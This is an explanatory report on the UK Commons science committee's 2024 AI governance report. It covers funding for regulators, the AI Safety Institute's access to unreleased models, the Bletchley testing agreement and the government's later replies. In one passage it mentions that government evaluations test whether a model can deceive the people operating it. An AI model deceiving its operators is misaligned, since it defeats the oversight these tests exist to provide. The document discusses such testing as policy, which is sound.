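# The UK Commons committee's 2024 AI report: funding for regulators and government access to unreleased models

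## Regulators, the AI Safety Institute and the Bletchley testing agreement before May 2024

In May 2024 the UK House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), in which it called the £10 million that ministers had promised to regulators "clearly insufficient". It also asked ministers to name any AI developer that had refused to let the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a testing body inside government, examine its models before release. Both complaints stem from ministers' decisions in 2023 and early 2024 to rely on existing regulators and the voluntary cooperation of AI companies, and to put off passing an AI law.

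### The committee and its inquiry

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs that examines the spending, administration and policy of a government department. This one covers the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry in charge of AI policy. Its members take evidence, question ministers in public and publish recommendations. They cannot force ministers to act, but the government answers their recommendations in writing. In May 2024 six of the eleven members, including the chair, Greg Clark, belonged to the governing Conservative Party, so ministers could not easily dismiss the report as opposition politics.

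The committee opened its inquiry on 20 October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over the next year and a half, its members heard 33 witnesses, published more than 100 written submissions and travelled to Boston, Washington and Brussels. In an interim report in August 2023, they urged ministers to include a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in that November's King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative programme. The speech contained no such bill, and the government replied that it wanted to learn more about what AI models could do before it legislated.

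### Existing regulators instead of an AI law

In March 2023, the UK government set out its approach to regulating AI in a white paper, a formal statement of its plans. It decided against a single AI regulator and instead asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields. Under these principles, AI systems should be safe, secure and robust, treat people fairly, and be as open and explainable as the setting requires. Someone should be accountable for them, and people they harm should be able to contest the outcome and have it put right.

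Under this scheme the Financial Conduct Authority would apply the principles to AI in banking and trading, the medicines regulator to AI in medical devices, and Ofcom to AI in communications and online services. Michelle Donelan, then secretary of state at DSIT, defended the choice in the committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) of 13 December. She argued that a stand-alone regulator would duplicate the work of the others, because AI is used in every sector, and would take a long time to build.

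The principles had no legal force. Ministers had said in the white paper that they expected to introduce a legal duty on regulators to have "due regard" to them, and Greg Clark asked Donelan how a one-clause bill creating that duty could possibly stifle innovation. Donelan answered that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on that aspect of AI alone. She said every country would have to legislate eventually, but an Act takes about a year to pass in Britain and the next generation of models was due within six months. This is a reasonable argument against rushing into rules about models nobody had yet seen, but a much weaker one against Clark's clause, which would have bound regulators and did not depend on what the next model could do.

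On 6 February 2024, the UK government announced £10 million to "jumpstart regulators' AI capabilities" in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to the consultation on the white paper. The response kept the principles on a non-statutory basis. The money was to pay for research and practical tools, and the accompanying press release, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, gave new technical tools for examining AI systems as an example. Ministers conceded that some regulators were less prepared than others. They did not say how the money would be divided, only that officials would work with regulators "in the coming months" to find the best uses.

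On the same day, the government asked 14 regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April. Each was to compare its current capability with what it thought it would need. Ministers had therefore set the funding total almost three months before the regulators were due to report their needs.

The £10 million was also a small part of a package worth more than £100 million, nearly £90 million of which went to nine research hubs and a research partnership with the United States. AISI, which is not a regulator, had £100 million for two financial years. But £10 million was much more than Donelan had cited in December, when MPs asked about extra support and she pointed to £2 million for the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which four of the regulators work together.

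In the February paper, ministers also accepted that the most capable general-purpose models did not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit, and that their developers might one day need binding rules. They warned that competition between companies was intense and that commercial incentives might not always match the public good. But the government would consider a law only if it was not sufficiently confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. Under that test, a company's failure to honour a voluntary testing agreement would count as evidence for legislation.

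### What AISI could and could not do

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) grew out of a taskforce on advanced AI that the government had set up earlier in 2023 under Ian Hogarth, who had investments across the industry and agreed to sell the relevant ones. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched it as a permanent body on 2 November 2023, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives its mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its staff would evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies and researchers. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. It might test whether the model makes a cyberattack or a biological weapon easier to prepare,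 or whether it can deceive the people operating it.

Officials explained why the state should test models that developers already test themselves in the committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) of 8 November, six days after the launch. Emran Mian, a director general at DSIT, spoke of companies "marking their own homework". Matt Clifford, who had represented the prime minister in preparing the summit at Bletchley Park, said that private firms lack the secret knowledge of cyber and biological threats that some of the tests require. He also said that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before release, at a time when it had no serious rival. He did not expect developers to keep having that much time, since a model has no customers while it is being tested.

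AISI was part of DSIT, and no Act of Parliament gave it legal powers for this task. The government stated that AISI "is not a regulator", that it would not declare any system safe and that it would take no responsibility for release decisions. Its staff could ask a company to hand over a model, hold back a launch or fix a fault, but could not require it to do so.

Clifford told the committee that AISI wanted to test models in whatever form their users would have them. He said it was not seeking model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, because the public would not get those either. If a company planned to offer a chatbot, AISI would test through the chatbot. If customers could fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own data, AISI would need to test it in that mode, and if the company planned to publish the whole model, the testers would need the whole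 model. AISI also wanted what Clifford called logging-free access, so that the testers' questions would not feed into later versions. Even this limited access required "hugely complex" contracts, because of commercial secrets, intellectual property and security, and officials were still negotiating them with three leading companies at that point.

Those three had made a loose promise before the summit. In June 2023, the New Statesman reported, Sunak told London Tech Week that the labs had committed to give "early or priority access" to models for research and safety purposes. Because of the "or", the labs could keep this promise by giving priority access to models already on sale, which would help researchers but would not allow testing before release.

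### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley Park

The AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day 28 countries, including China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement about the risks of advanced AI. The testing agreement, a separate document, came out of a smaller session on the second day, which the British organisers restricted to governments they considered like-minded. China did not attend that session. Clifford explained to the committee that Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets, and that such safety testing was intrusive enough to need long-standing cooperation on security.

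That session produced *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement the UK government issued as chair. The government participants were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The industry participants were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

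The committee's report refers to "nine leading AI developers" in the main text but lists all ten names in the footnote. According to Clifford's evidence, the organisers invited nine companies: the seven that had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House that summer, the French company Mistral, and Elon Musk's company. Google was one of the seven, and it owns Google DeepMind, so the statement lists one company twice.

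The statement uses soft language for what these companies undertook. The participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating on testing. They "acknowledged" that someone should rigorously assess the risks of new models before and after deployment, and that developers have a responsibility to devise and conduct safety testing. They "expressed the shared ambition" of working together to put the outcomes into practice. The governments made the more definite plans in the statement, such as investing in public testing capacity and developing shared standards. No company undertakes in the statement to give any model to AISI or anyone else by a given time.

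The agreement was also limited by geography. Governments recognised a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) "developed within their countries", but most of the companies taking part were American. Another sentence preserves the responsibilities of governments in countries where companies only deploy a model, but it gives those governments no right to test the model.

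Ministers described the agreement in much firmer terms than the statement of 2 November. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models "before they are released", and welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen Britain's "privileged access" to their models. The UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, described a "historic agreement" and a "ground-breaking plan". In December Donelan told the committee that the companies had "voluntarily signed up" to allow testing before deployment. By February 2024 the government wrote that leading developers had "committed to sharing" their most powerful models with governments, and had "pledged" priority access to AISI. The wording had moved from recognising to committing in three months, although the statement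 itself had not changed.

The trade publication UKTN, in *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023), reported on the day of the announcement that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. Six days later the Labour MP Dawn Butler asked Clifford whether the developers had agreed to provide full access. Clifford replied that they had agreed to access "consistent with pre-deployment testing for extreme risks", but that the agreement was "not a law" and the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

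The published text of the Bletchley testing agreement contains no promise by the companies to give access to unreleased models. A sceptic can also point to what their executives said at AISI's launch. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others welcomed the institute and looked forward to working with it, and Nick Clegg of Meta offered help with developing benchmarks, but none of them mentioned handing over an unreleased model.

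Clifford, however, who had helped to organise the session, told the committee without hedging that all nine companies had signed up to give access. It is quite possible that executives said more at the session than officials could get into a joint text, or that the real undertakings were in the confidential contracts with the three labs. Either way, outsiders could not check the undertakings and had no public statement to hold a company to.

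### Reports of missing access

The first public sign of trouble came on 19 April 2024, in a Politico article headlined "Rishi Sunak struggles to implement his 'landmark' AI testing deal". According to the committee's later summary of the article, only Google DeepMind had allowed AISI to test a model, Gemini, before release, while Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to grant access to unreleased models. Politico cited four people close to the matter as saying that neither OpenAI nor Meta, both about to launch new models, had given AISI access. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without prior testing by AISI. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote in its newsletter that the reporting suggested the Bletchley commitments had "fallen through".

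Meta was one of two companies that gave Politico their side. Clegg, its president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, objected to companies "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction", and said that Meta's principal relationship was with the American AI Safety Institute. Meta develops its models in the United States, and dealing only with the American institute does not appear to breach the text of the Bletchley statement, though it looks like a breach of the agreement as Sunak described it.

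Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing "is a nice idea but very difficult to implement," and said Anthropic was working with AISI on how governments might do it. Clifford's description of the access contracts makes Clark's claim plausible, although London-based Google DeepMind had evidently found a way to do such testing.

The article relied on anonymous sources, and its account may have been incomplete. At least one writer on AI safety has claimed to have heard privately, from people at AISI and at one of the companies, that the article was badly wrong and that Google DeepMind was not the only developer sharing models early. That claim is secondhand and also relies on unnamed sources. The government could have settled the matter by publishing a list of the models AISI had tested before release.

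Greg Clark had asked for something close to that on 17 April, two days before the article appeared. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024), a copy of the official Commons record, includes the exchange. Clark said that leading developers were about to release more sophisticated models, and asked Donelan to confirm that AISI had had access to them, "as was agreed at Bletchley Park". He also asked whether developers had changed their models when AISI requested it.

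Donelan replied that AISI was the first institute in the world to be testing models both before and after deployment, in line with the Bletchley agreement. Her statement was compatible with Politico's account, since testing a single Gemini model would be enough to make it true. She would not say which models AISI was testing because the information was "highly commercially sensitive". Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that ministers were still declining to answer on that ground in January 2026. Donelan did not directly answer the question about changes to models, saying instead that "where risks are found, we expect relevant action to be taken". She said that developers were responsible for making their models safe and that the government was committed to holding them to account, but she did not say what power it would use.

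## What the committee asked for in May 2024

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee agreed its report on 23 May 2024, the day after Sunak called a general election for 4 July, and published it on 28 May. Five of its eleven members attended the final meeting. All five were Conservatives, and Stephen Metcalfe chaired in place of Greg Clark. They approved all 211 paragraphs without a vote, according to the minutes. Because Parliament was about to dissolve, and the committee with it, the members addressed many of their recommendations to "the next Government".

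### Was £10 million too little?

British regulators get their money in different ways. The Financial Conduct Authority is funded entirely by fees from the firms it regulates. Ofcom charges broadcasters, telecoms companies and postal firms according to their revenue and the work it does in their sectors, but the Treasury caps its total spending. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, supplements its fees with a government grant.

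The committee's main witness on funding was Dame Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, who gave evidence in October 2023. The members quoted her warning that Ofcom had lived for years under a flat cash cap, a limit that stays the same in pounds while prices rise. Dawes expected this to create "real constraints" at some point, and said Ofcom would need new resources if ministers asked it to do more on AI. But the members left out her next statement, that Ofcom's resourcing was "broadly adequate right now" for its existing remit. Clark had also asked her whether about 50 specialists in data science and machine learning, out of some 1,350 staff, were enough, and she thought they were for now.

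The members had some support from other bodies. A House of Lords committee had found in February 2024 that some regulators seemed to lack the money for even their existing functions, and that others had taken on new duties without extra money. Some regulators had also told the Committee on Standards in Public Life, an advisory body, that tight budgets limited how fast and how widely they could deal with AI. The members quoted no estimate from either body of what AI work would cost.

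The members made one calculation of their own. Divided equally among the 14 regulators that ministers had asked for AI plans, £10 million comes to about £714,000 each, which they put at roughly 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover. The newspaper headline they cited gave that turnover as £8 billion, which would make the share 0.0089%. Their figure fits the £8.4 billion for the year to June 2023 in City AM's *Microsoft’s UK revenue soars on success of cloud storage services*, which is equivalent to £714,000 about every 45 minutes.

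This shows an enormous gap in resources, but it doesn't show what it costs to supervise AI. Microsoft's turnover includes software and hardware, not just AI. UKTN's *Microsoft UK profits soar as it adds 600 staff amid AI boom* (2024) reports that the company credited the year's growth to demand for cloud services. The equal split was the committee's assumption, and the £10 million came on top of whatever the regulators already spent on AI.

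The percentage also falls when Microsoft's sales rise, although higher sales do not by themselves make a regulator's job harder. Microsoft's UK turnover rose to £9.62 billion the following year, according to City AM's *Microsoft cuts UK jobs as sales near £10bn and profit surges*, which lowers each regulator's share to 0.0074%.

At Microsoft's average cost per UK employee, which City AM gives as £183,000 a year, £714,000 would pay for just under four people for one year. The full £10 million would pay for about 55, slightly more than Ofcom's existing team of specialists. Regulators pay less than Microsoft, so they could hire more, but they also lose people to better-paid jobs. Will Hayter of the Competition and Markets Authority told the committee that the authority's budget would have to grow tenfold to match technology salaries, which he did not think would be a responsible use of public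 money. Four extra specialists might be plenty for a small regulator whose firms buy AI tools off the shelf, but far too few for one that has to investigate a large developer.

The size of the companies does matter when it lets them outstaff the government. When Donelan gave evidence to the committee in December 2023, Clark put it to her that the largest companies would always have many times more people working to influence her department than it had to respond to them. The same imbalance would appear in a contested investigation, where a rich company can keep hiring lawyers and engineers. But someone could estimate the cost of giving the regulator enough staff for that case without looking at the company's turnover.

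The obvious place to look for such estimates was the regulators' plans, which were supposed to set out their needs. The government had published the plans online by 1 May, three weeks before the committee met. The committee cited them in its argument about funding, but only for the number of regulators.

Figures for existing spending would also have helped. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* records a request for the budget and staff that each of DSIT's regulators devoted to AI. The department replied that AI work was part of their wider activity and hard to separate out. Without those figures, nobody outside the regulators could tell whether the new money would double their work on AI or barely change it. The committee may well have been right that £10 million was too little, but its evidence doesn't justify the word "clearly".

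### The proposed levy on industry

The committee wanted the next government to announce more money for regulators, in an amount agreed with them and "commensurate to the scale of the task", but did not propose a figure. It also asked the government to consider a one-off or recurring levy on industry to supplement or replace public funding for regulators' AI work. It did not say which companies should pay, how much they should pay, or who should collect the levy.

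There is a decent case for a levy. Financial firms and broadcasters already pay for their own regulation, and it seems fair that companies whose products create extra work for regulators should pay for that work. The income could grow with the industry, and because it would recur, regulators could hire permanent staff, which is risky with a single fixed sum.

The first difficulty with an industry levy is deciding who counts as the AI industry. Banks, hospitals and recruiters all use AI. If every user had to contribute, banks would pay twice, because they already pay fees to the Financial Conduct Authority. A levy only on developers would make a few mostly American companies pay for the supervision of uses they don't control. A levy could also make regulators reluctant to upset the companies that fund them.

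Hayter and Dawes both told the committee that heavy regulation can favour large, established companies, because they can best afford to comply. They were talking about rules, but a badly designed levy could also put start-ups at a disadvantage. Exempting companies below a certain revenue would remove most of that problem. The cost would be small for the largest developers, since £10 million is about 1.5% of the £652 million pre-tax profit that Microsoft's UK business made in the year to June 2023.

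The members did not discuss a more practical obstacle. Ofcom could already charge the companies it regulates. Its difficulty was a cap on its spending, so a levy would not help Ofcom unless the Treasury raised the cap. Parliament would also normally have to authorise a new compulsory charge, and ministers had just declined to introduce even a one-clause AI bill.

### What ministers were to disclose about access

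On access to unreleased models, the committee relied on a Politico report from April 2024. It wrote that it was "concerned by suggestions" that AISI could not get the models it had been set up to test. "If true", it said, this would undermine AISI's mission and its ability to increase public trust. AISI had published results for five models on 20 May, but all five had already been released to the public, so the results did not show whether it could get unreleased ones.

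The committee asked the government to state in its reply:

- which models AISI had tested before deployment
- what kind of testing it had done
- a summary of what it had found
- whether developers had changed their models as a result
- whether any developer had declined to make a change when asked
- which models AISI had been unable to get access to, and why
- the name of any developer that had refused access, and its justification.

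The fifth item would probably have mattered most to the public, because it would have shown whether a company had declined government testers' request to fix a problem.

The committee wanted companies named only if they had refused access. AISI might have missed a model without being refused, because it never asked, because contract negotiations dragged on, or because the company offered access too late to be useful. The condition would have spared such companies the accusation of refusal but given them little other protection, since a list of the models AISI had failed to get would identify their makers anyway.

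In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's press release, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, Clark dropped the condition and called for ministers to name any developers "who do not submit their models", which would include a company that AISI had never approached. He also said the Bletchley summit had produced an agreement that developers "would submit new models", where the report had referred only to a "reported agreement". Some coverage was even less cautious, with Rowe's *MPs on AI* stating as fact that AISI had been unable to access some developers' models.

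### Naming companies without legal powers

Ministers did not need a new law to publish a list, although they might have needed to renegotiate confidentiality terms with the companies. A list could embarrass a company that had publicly supported testing and then avoided it, but it would have less effect on a company willing to defend its position. Meta's Nick Clegg had already told Politico that Meta would deal mainly with the American institute, so naming Meta would have added little to what the public knew.

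A published list of refusals would have been more valuable as evidence. The government's test for legislating depended partly on whether companies carried out voluntary measures, and only ministers had the information needed to apply it. The list would have let MPs judge for themselves whether the voluntary approach was working. It would also have cleared any company that Politico's sources had wrongly accused.

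A later case suggests what public criticism can do. In August 2025, 60 parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety pledges when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without details of its safety testing. *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge* reports that TIME, which had the letter first, confirmed for the first time that AISI had not had the model before release. This disclosure accompanied the publicity but came months too late for anyone to test the model before the public used it.

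The same episode shows how companies can argue over definitions. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), the signatories asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible. OpenAI had said it published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model". These disputes were about safety reports, but a company accused of withholding a model from AISI could make the same arguments. The committee had asked about "pre-deployment" testing in 2024 without saying when deployment begins.

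Naming also has drawbacks. Donelan had already refused to identify the models under test because the information was commercially sensitive. That is a good reason to keep quiet about a product rivals have not heard of, but it weakens once the product is on sale. Test findings are harder to publish, since a detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help others do the same. The committee asked only for a summary, which would reduce that risk.

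The committee's proposal could also discourage cooperation, since every test depended on a company's consent. A company that let the testers in would risk publication of its model's faults and of any changes it had declined to make, while keeping them out would risk only one bad headline. Some companies might reasonably keep the testers out, and AISI's staff might hesitate to request a change if they knew that the company's refusal would become public.

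These drawbacks do not apply equally to everything on the list. Ministers could have published the names of the models AISI had tested, with dates, once each was on sale. That would have done very little harm and answered most of Clark's question. Publishing the findings and the changes companies had declined to make was a harder choice, because it might have discouraged companies from taking part.

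### Keeping the existing approach, but being ready to legislate

The committee made both demands while still supporting the government's approach of working through existing regulators. In August 2023 it had called for a bill, but it now asked the next government only to "stand ready" to legislate if regulators, existing laws and voluntary commitments proved insufficient. Metcalfe, who chaired the final meeting, had told Donelan in December 2023 that he was "quite pleased" to see no AI bill in the King's Speech, because nobody could tell him what it should contain.

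The committee asked the government to publish the criteria that would trigger legislation, so that being ready to legislate would not become an excuse for doing nothing. It suggested basing the criteria on a model's performance or the computing power used to train it. Ministers would report to Parliament every quarter on whether the criteria had been met. The committee also wanted the next government to finish and publish the review of gaps in regulators' powers, since there was no time left to fix any gaps before the election.

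That review mattered to the argument about money because extra funding doesn't help where no regulator is responsible. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* cites a 2023 analysis by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies data and AI. The institute found that "large swathes" of the economy had no regulator or only partial regulation, including recruitment and much of the work of central government departments.

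The committee did not ask for AISI to have the power to compel a company to hand over a model, and neither of its suggested triggers for legislation concerned how companies behaved. If a minister named a company and it still refused access, the committee recommended no specific next step beyond its general advice to be ready to legislate.

### Reactions in May and June 2024

The report appeared in the first week of the election campaign and drew little recorded response. DSIT said the same day that it was improving regulators' skills as part of a wider £100 million package, according to LBC's *AI regulators in UK are ‘under-resourced’, warns science committee chairman* (2024). That did not answer the criticism, because the regulators' share of the package was the same £10 million. Computer Weekly asked the department whether AISI had tested all the models that companies had agreed to provide,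 but got no response.

Neither outlet quoted a developer, trade association or campaign group responding to the report. Nor did Tech Monitor, which covered both the levy and the call to name companies. Lewis Silkin's *Governing the ungovernable* (2024) summarised the recommendations for the law firm's clients. The government's formal reply did not appear until 10 January 2025, when the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee of the new Parliament published it.

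## The government's January 2025 reply and the money for regulators since

Labour won the general election of 4 July 2024, and Keir Starmer replaced Sunak as prime minister. The formal reply to the committee, House of Commons paper HC 591, therefore came from ministers who had not made the policy the report criticised. They had less reason than their predecessors to defend the regulators' £10 million or the Bletchley testing agreement, although they now depended on the same companies for access to models. They responded to all 62 of the committee's recommendations, according to *Governance of AI*, Whittaker's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon.

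### What ministers disclosed about access

The committee had asked for details of AISI's pre-release testing and the names of any companies that had refused access. According to Whittaker, ministers replied that AISI was working with multiple developers, but that they could not publish many of the details because these were commercially sensitive. Donelan had given Greg Clark much the same reason in April 2024.

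The government's reply almost certainly named no company that had refused access. Whittaker mentions none, nor any model that AISI had failed to get or change that a developer had declined to make. The same is true of three other legal summaries: Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). If ministers had accused a company of refusing, lawyers writing for technology clients would hardly have left out its name.

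Commercial sensitivity did not justify withholding everything. Without revealing anyone's plans, ministers could have said how many models AISI had asked for and how many it had received before release.

According to Wiggin's summary, work was continuing on securing access agreements with frontier developers for testing both before and after deployment. Sunak had announced a "landmark agreement" on such testing fourteen months earlier. AISI may have had no agreement with some companies, or it may have been widening agreements it already had, and answers to the committee's questions would have shown which.

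### A promised law and a legal basis for AISI

Labour went further than the committee on legislation by promising to consult shortly on a "highly targeted" law placing binding requirements on the few companies developing the most powerful AI systems. A&O Shearman reports that the government agreed with the committee that AI needed specific legislation, although the committee's 2024 report had asked ministers only to "stand ready". Whittaker expected the consultation in spring 2025. Ministers repeated the promise on 3 February in a statement on cyber-security, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 3rd February 2025* (2025), and said the law would build on voluntary commitments that AI companies had made at a summit in Seoul the previous year.

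The reply also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing. An Act of Parliament could set out AISI's functions and make it harder for a later government to close it or change its purpose, but these provisions would not oblige companies to do anything. The Climate Change Committee, for example, has a statutory footing under the Climate Change Act 2008, but it advises the government and Parliament and cannot order a company to cut its emissions.

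Parliament would have to create a separate duty for developers to let AISI demand a model. It would need to decide which models the duty covered, how long before release companies had to provide them, and what the penalty for refusing would be. It would also have to consider what to do if a foreign developer delayed its British launch rather than comply. In the January reply, ministers described a more modest aim of strengthening AISI's role "leading voluntary collaboration with AI developers".

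The power to compel companies need not belong to AISI. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, from the think tank founded by former Labour prime minister Tony Blair, treats a regulator for frontier AI as a separate decision. It says Parliament might leave the regulator to a later bill and give ministers interim powers. Labour's binding requirements could have worked in a similar way, with AISI running the tests and someone else punishing companies that refused them. This might have helped AISI stay on good terms with the companies. The government left such questions to the consultation.

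### What happened to the £10 million

Ministers wrote that they were "committed to ensuring that regulators have the right expertise and resources" and promised in general terms to keep funding regulators' AI capabilities. None of the four legal summaries gives an amount or mentions an answer on the committee's proposed levy. Lawyers would probably also have noticed a new charge on the AI companies they represent.

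Ministers also pointed to the Regulatory Innovation Office, which they had set up inside DSIT in October 2024. According to SCL, it was meant to help regulators update their rules, approve products faster and work together. In its first annual report, the Regulatory Innovation Office (2025) says its remit is to ensure that regulation "enables innovation in science and technology rather than obstructing it". The committee had complained of a different problem, that regulators might lack the means to oversee AI. The Office does list a shortage of staff and skills among the obstacles it wants to remove, but it says regulators need the extra capacity for "innovation-enabling activities" such as sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision.

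The £10 million is hard to trace. While Donelan was still in office, an MP asked how much of it her department had allocated. In its answer, available on Parallel Parliament, the department gave no amount and said that officials were still designing the mechanism. It expected to launch the fund in summer 2024 and allocate the money over that financial year and the next. An equal split would have given each of the 14 regulators about £357,000 a year.

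The election came before the fund was due to open. In August 2024 the new government scrapped £1.3 billion of its predecessor's technology programmes. Computer Weekly named two of them, a supercomputer in Edinburgh and a scheme to give researchers computing power, but not the regulators' fund. There appears to be no public statement of when that fund opened, which regulators received money or how much they spent. The Regulatory Innovation Office's annual report does not mention the £10 million, although it covers a year in which DSIT should have been paying the money out.

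In June 2025 Feryal Clark, a DSIT minister, said in a written answer on Parallel Parliament that the government had committed to "identifying capability needs for regulators". The regulators' 2024 plans should already have set out those needs.

DSIT does not seem to have been short of money overall. The National Audit Office's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025) reports that the department spent £735.5 million less than its estimate that year, the first of the fund's two years. The regulators' entire £10 million would have been about 1.4% of that underspend. However, departments cannot move money freely between budgets, and the figure doesn't show that the regulators' money was part of the underspend.

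### The £2.7 million announced in September 2025

On 3 September 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced £2.7 million to develop regulators' capability in AI. According to the UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*, the money was meant to help regulators "streamline the regulatory environment" and speed up the commercialisation of new technologies. Seven weeks later the Regulatory Innovation Office said its "new" AI Capability Fund was worth up to £3.6 million, without explaining the extra £900,000.

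The fund paid for the following projects:

| Recipient | Project | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum | A single online library of digital rules and policy | Advice to businesses |
| Ofgem, the energy regulator | An AI tool to speed up funding for infrastructure projects | Regulator's own use of AI |
| Civil Aviation Authority | AI to analyse accident reports, and AI assistants and simulators to help with drone approvals | Regulator's own use of AI |
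| Office for Nuclear Regulation | A sandbox for AI in nuclear installations | Oversight of other people's AI |
| Information Commissioner's Office | Preparation for real-world tests of AI data protection technologies | Oversight of other people's AI |
| Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles | Research on rules for off-road autonomous vehicles | Oversight of other people's AI |

"AI capability" thus covered both using AI and regulating it. A regulator that uses AI to read accident reports may become better at preventing accidents and free staff for other work, but it does not learn how to examine an AI system that an airline has bought. The committee had been worried about regulators' ability to examine such systems, and only half of the projects dealt with that directly.

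DRCF (2025) reports that the forum received £800,000 for the library, which builds on an advice service that the forum's four member regulators started in April 2024. The only other award whose size is public is £261,028, which the nuclear regulator won in a competition for a project running from September 2025 to March 2026. Together, the two awards make up just under 30% of the £3.6 million.

The nuclear project is the best example of money that improved oversight. In *ONR awarded quarter of a million pounds to develop AI capability* (2025), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) proposed two test cases, in which AI would interpret X-ray images of welds and sort nuclear waste by radioactivity. Mistakes in either could be dangerous, so inspectors have good reason to learn how such systems fail. *ONR publishes findings of regulatory sandboxing to develop AI capability* (2026) reports that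 by May 2026 ONR was finalising a handbook for future sandboxes and paying for more inspector training. The regulator planned a formal review a year later.

Ministers called the fund new, but they launched it in the second of the two years over which DSIT had planned to allocate the £10 million, so it may have been what remained of that money under another name. If so, regulators received at most 36% of what ministers had announced in 2024. If the fund was separate, the whole £10 million is still unaccounted for.

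In October 2025 the Regulatory Innovation Office awarded about £8.9 million in the fourth round of the Regulators' Pioneer Fund, some of it to AI projects. Ministers could fairly cite this spending, which together with the £3.6 million comes to more than £10 million. But the Pioneer Fund isn't really a substitute for the AI fund that ministers had promised regulators, because it had already run three rounds, and it also pays local councils and supports work that has little to do with AI, such as finding new uses for disused tunnels under London.

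### The letter to 19 regulators

On 28 January 2026 the government again asked regulators for plans. In *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation* (2026), Kendall, the technology secretary, and Kyle, by then the business secretary, asked each regulator to publish a plan by May for enabling safe innovation with AI. The plan was to cover guidance on how existing rules apply to AI, and approval procedures that suit products that change after approval. Regulators were also to consider making anonymised or synthetic data available, and to set up sandboxes where these would help. They were to report every year on how their approach had "enabled innovation and growth".

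The template for this letter offers no money and, unlike the 2024 request, does not ask regulators what capability they need. It asks them for "transparent metrics" on innovation and growth, but not for a count of the AI failures they have found or the harm they have prevented, so a regulator that blocked a dangerous product would have no obvious place to record it.

Ministers also chose the recipients with growth in mind. The UK government's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026) says the government wrote to regulators in the fields where it thought AI had most to offer, such as finance, law and the life sciences. The list does not include Ofcom, whose chief executive had been the committee's main witness on funding, or the Equality and Human Rights Commission. A week later, both gave evidence on harm from AI to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, alongside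 the Information Commissioner's Office. The Joint Committee's *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026) records the session. Computer Weekly reported from it that regulators needed more funding and closer cooperation to deal with such harm.

The government's support for regulators had clearly shifted towards faster adoption, although addressing risk was never its only aim. PublicTechnology's *Ministers commit £10m to boost regulators’ AI expertise* (2024) quotes a passage saying the 2024 money was for "practical tools to address AI risks and opportunities", and the policy behind the funding already had "pro-innovation" in its title. But the Conservatives' example was a tool for examining AI systems, while Labour's first example was a tool for approving energy projects faster.

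Labour ministers denied that this meant weaker protection. Kyle said the funding "isn't about cutting safety corners", and the government argued in its January letter that people will adopt AI only if they are confident it is safe. The Regulatory Innovation Office, arguing against delay, agreed that regulators should care about safety but wanted them to weigh the benefits of a new product too. It cited drones that carry blood samples between London hospitals in two minutes instead of thirty. This argument is good where a regulator already understands a product but is slow. It is weaker for an AI system that the regulator lacks the staff to assess, because a faster decision would be less informed.

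Ministers also assumed that regulation was holding AI back, but there is some reason to doubt this in the reply that Breeden and Woods (2026) sent on 1 April for the Bank of England and its Prudential Regulation Authority. According to Financial Institutions News' *BoE and PRA respond on AI in financial services*, they noted that firms surveyed in 2022 saw no particular regulatory barriers to adopting AI safely. The firms worried more about differences between countries' regulators and about relying on other companies' models and data. The survey is only weak evidence, even about finance, because it predates most of today's AI products and firms may be reluctant to complain to their supervisors.

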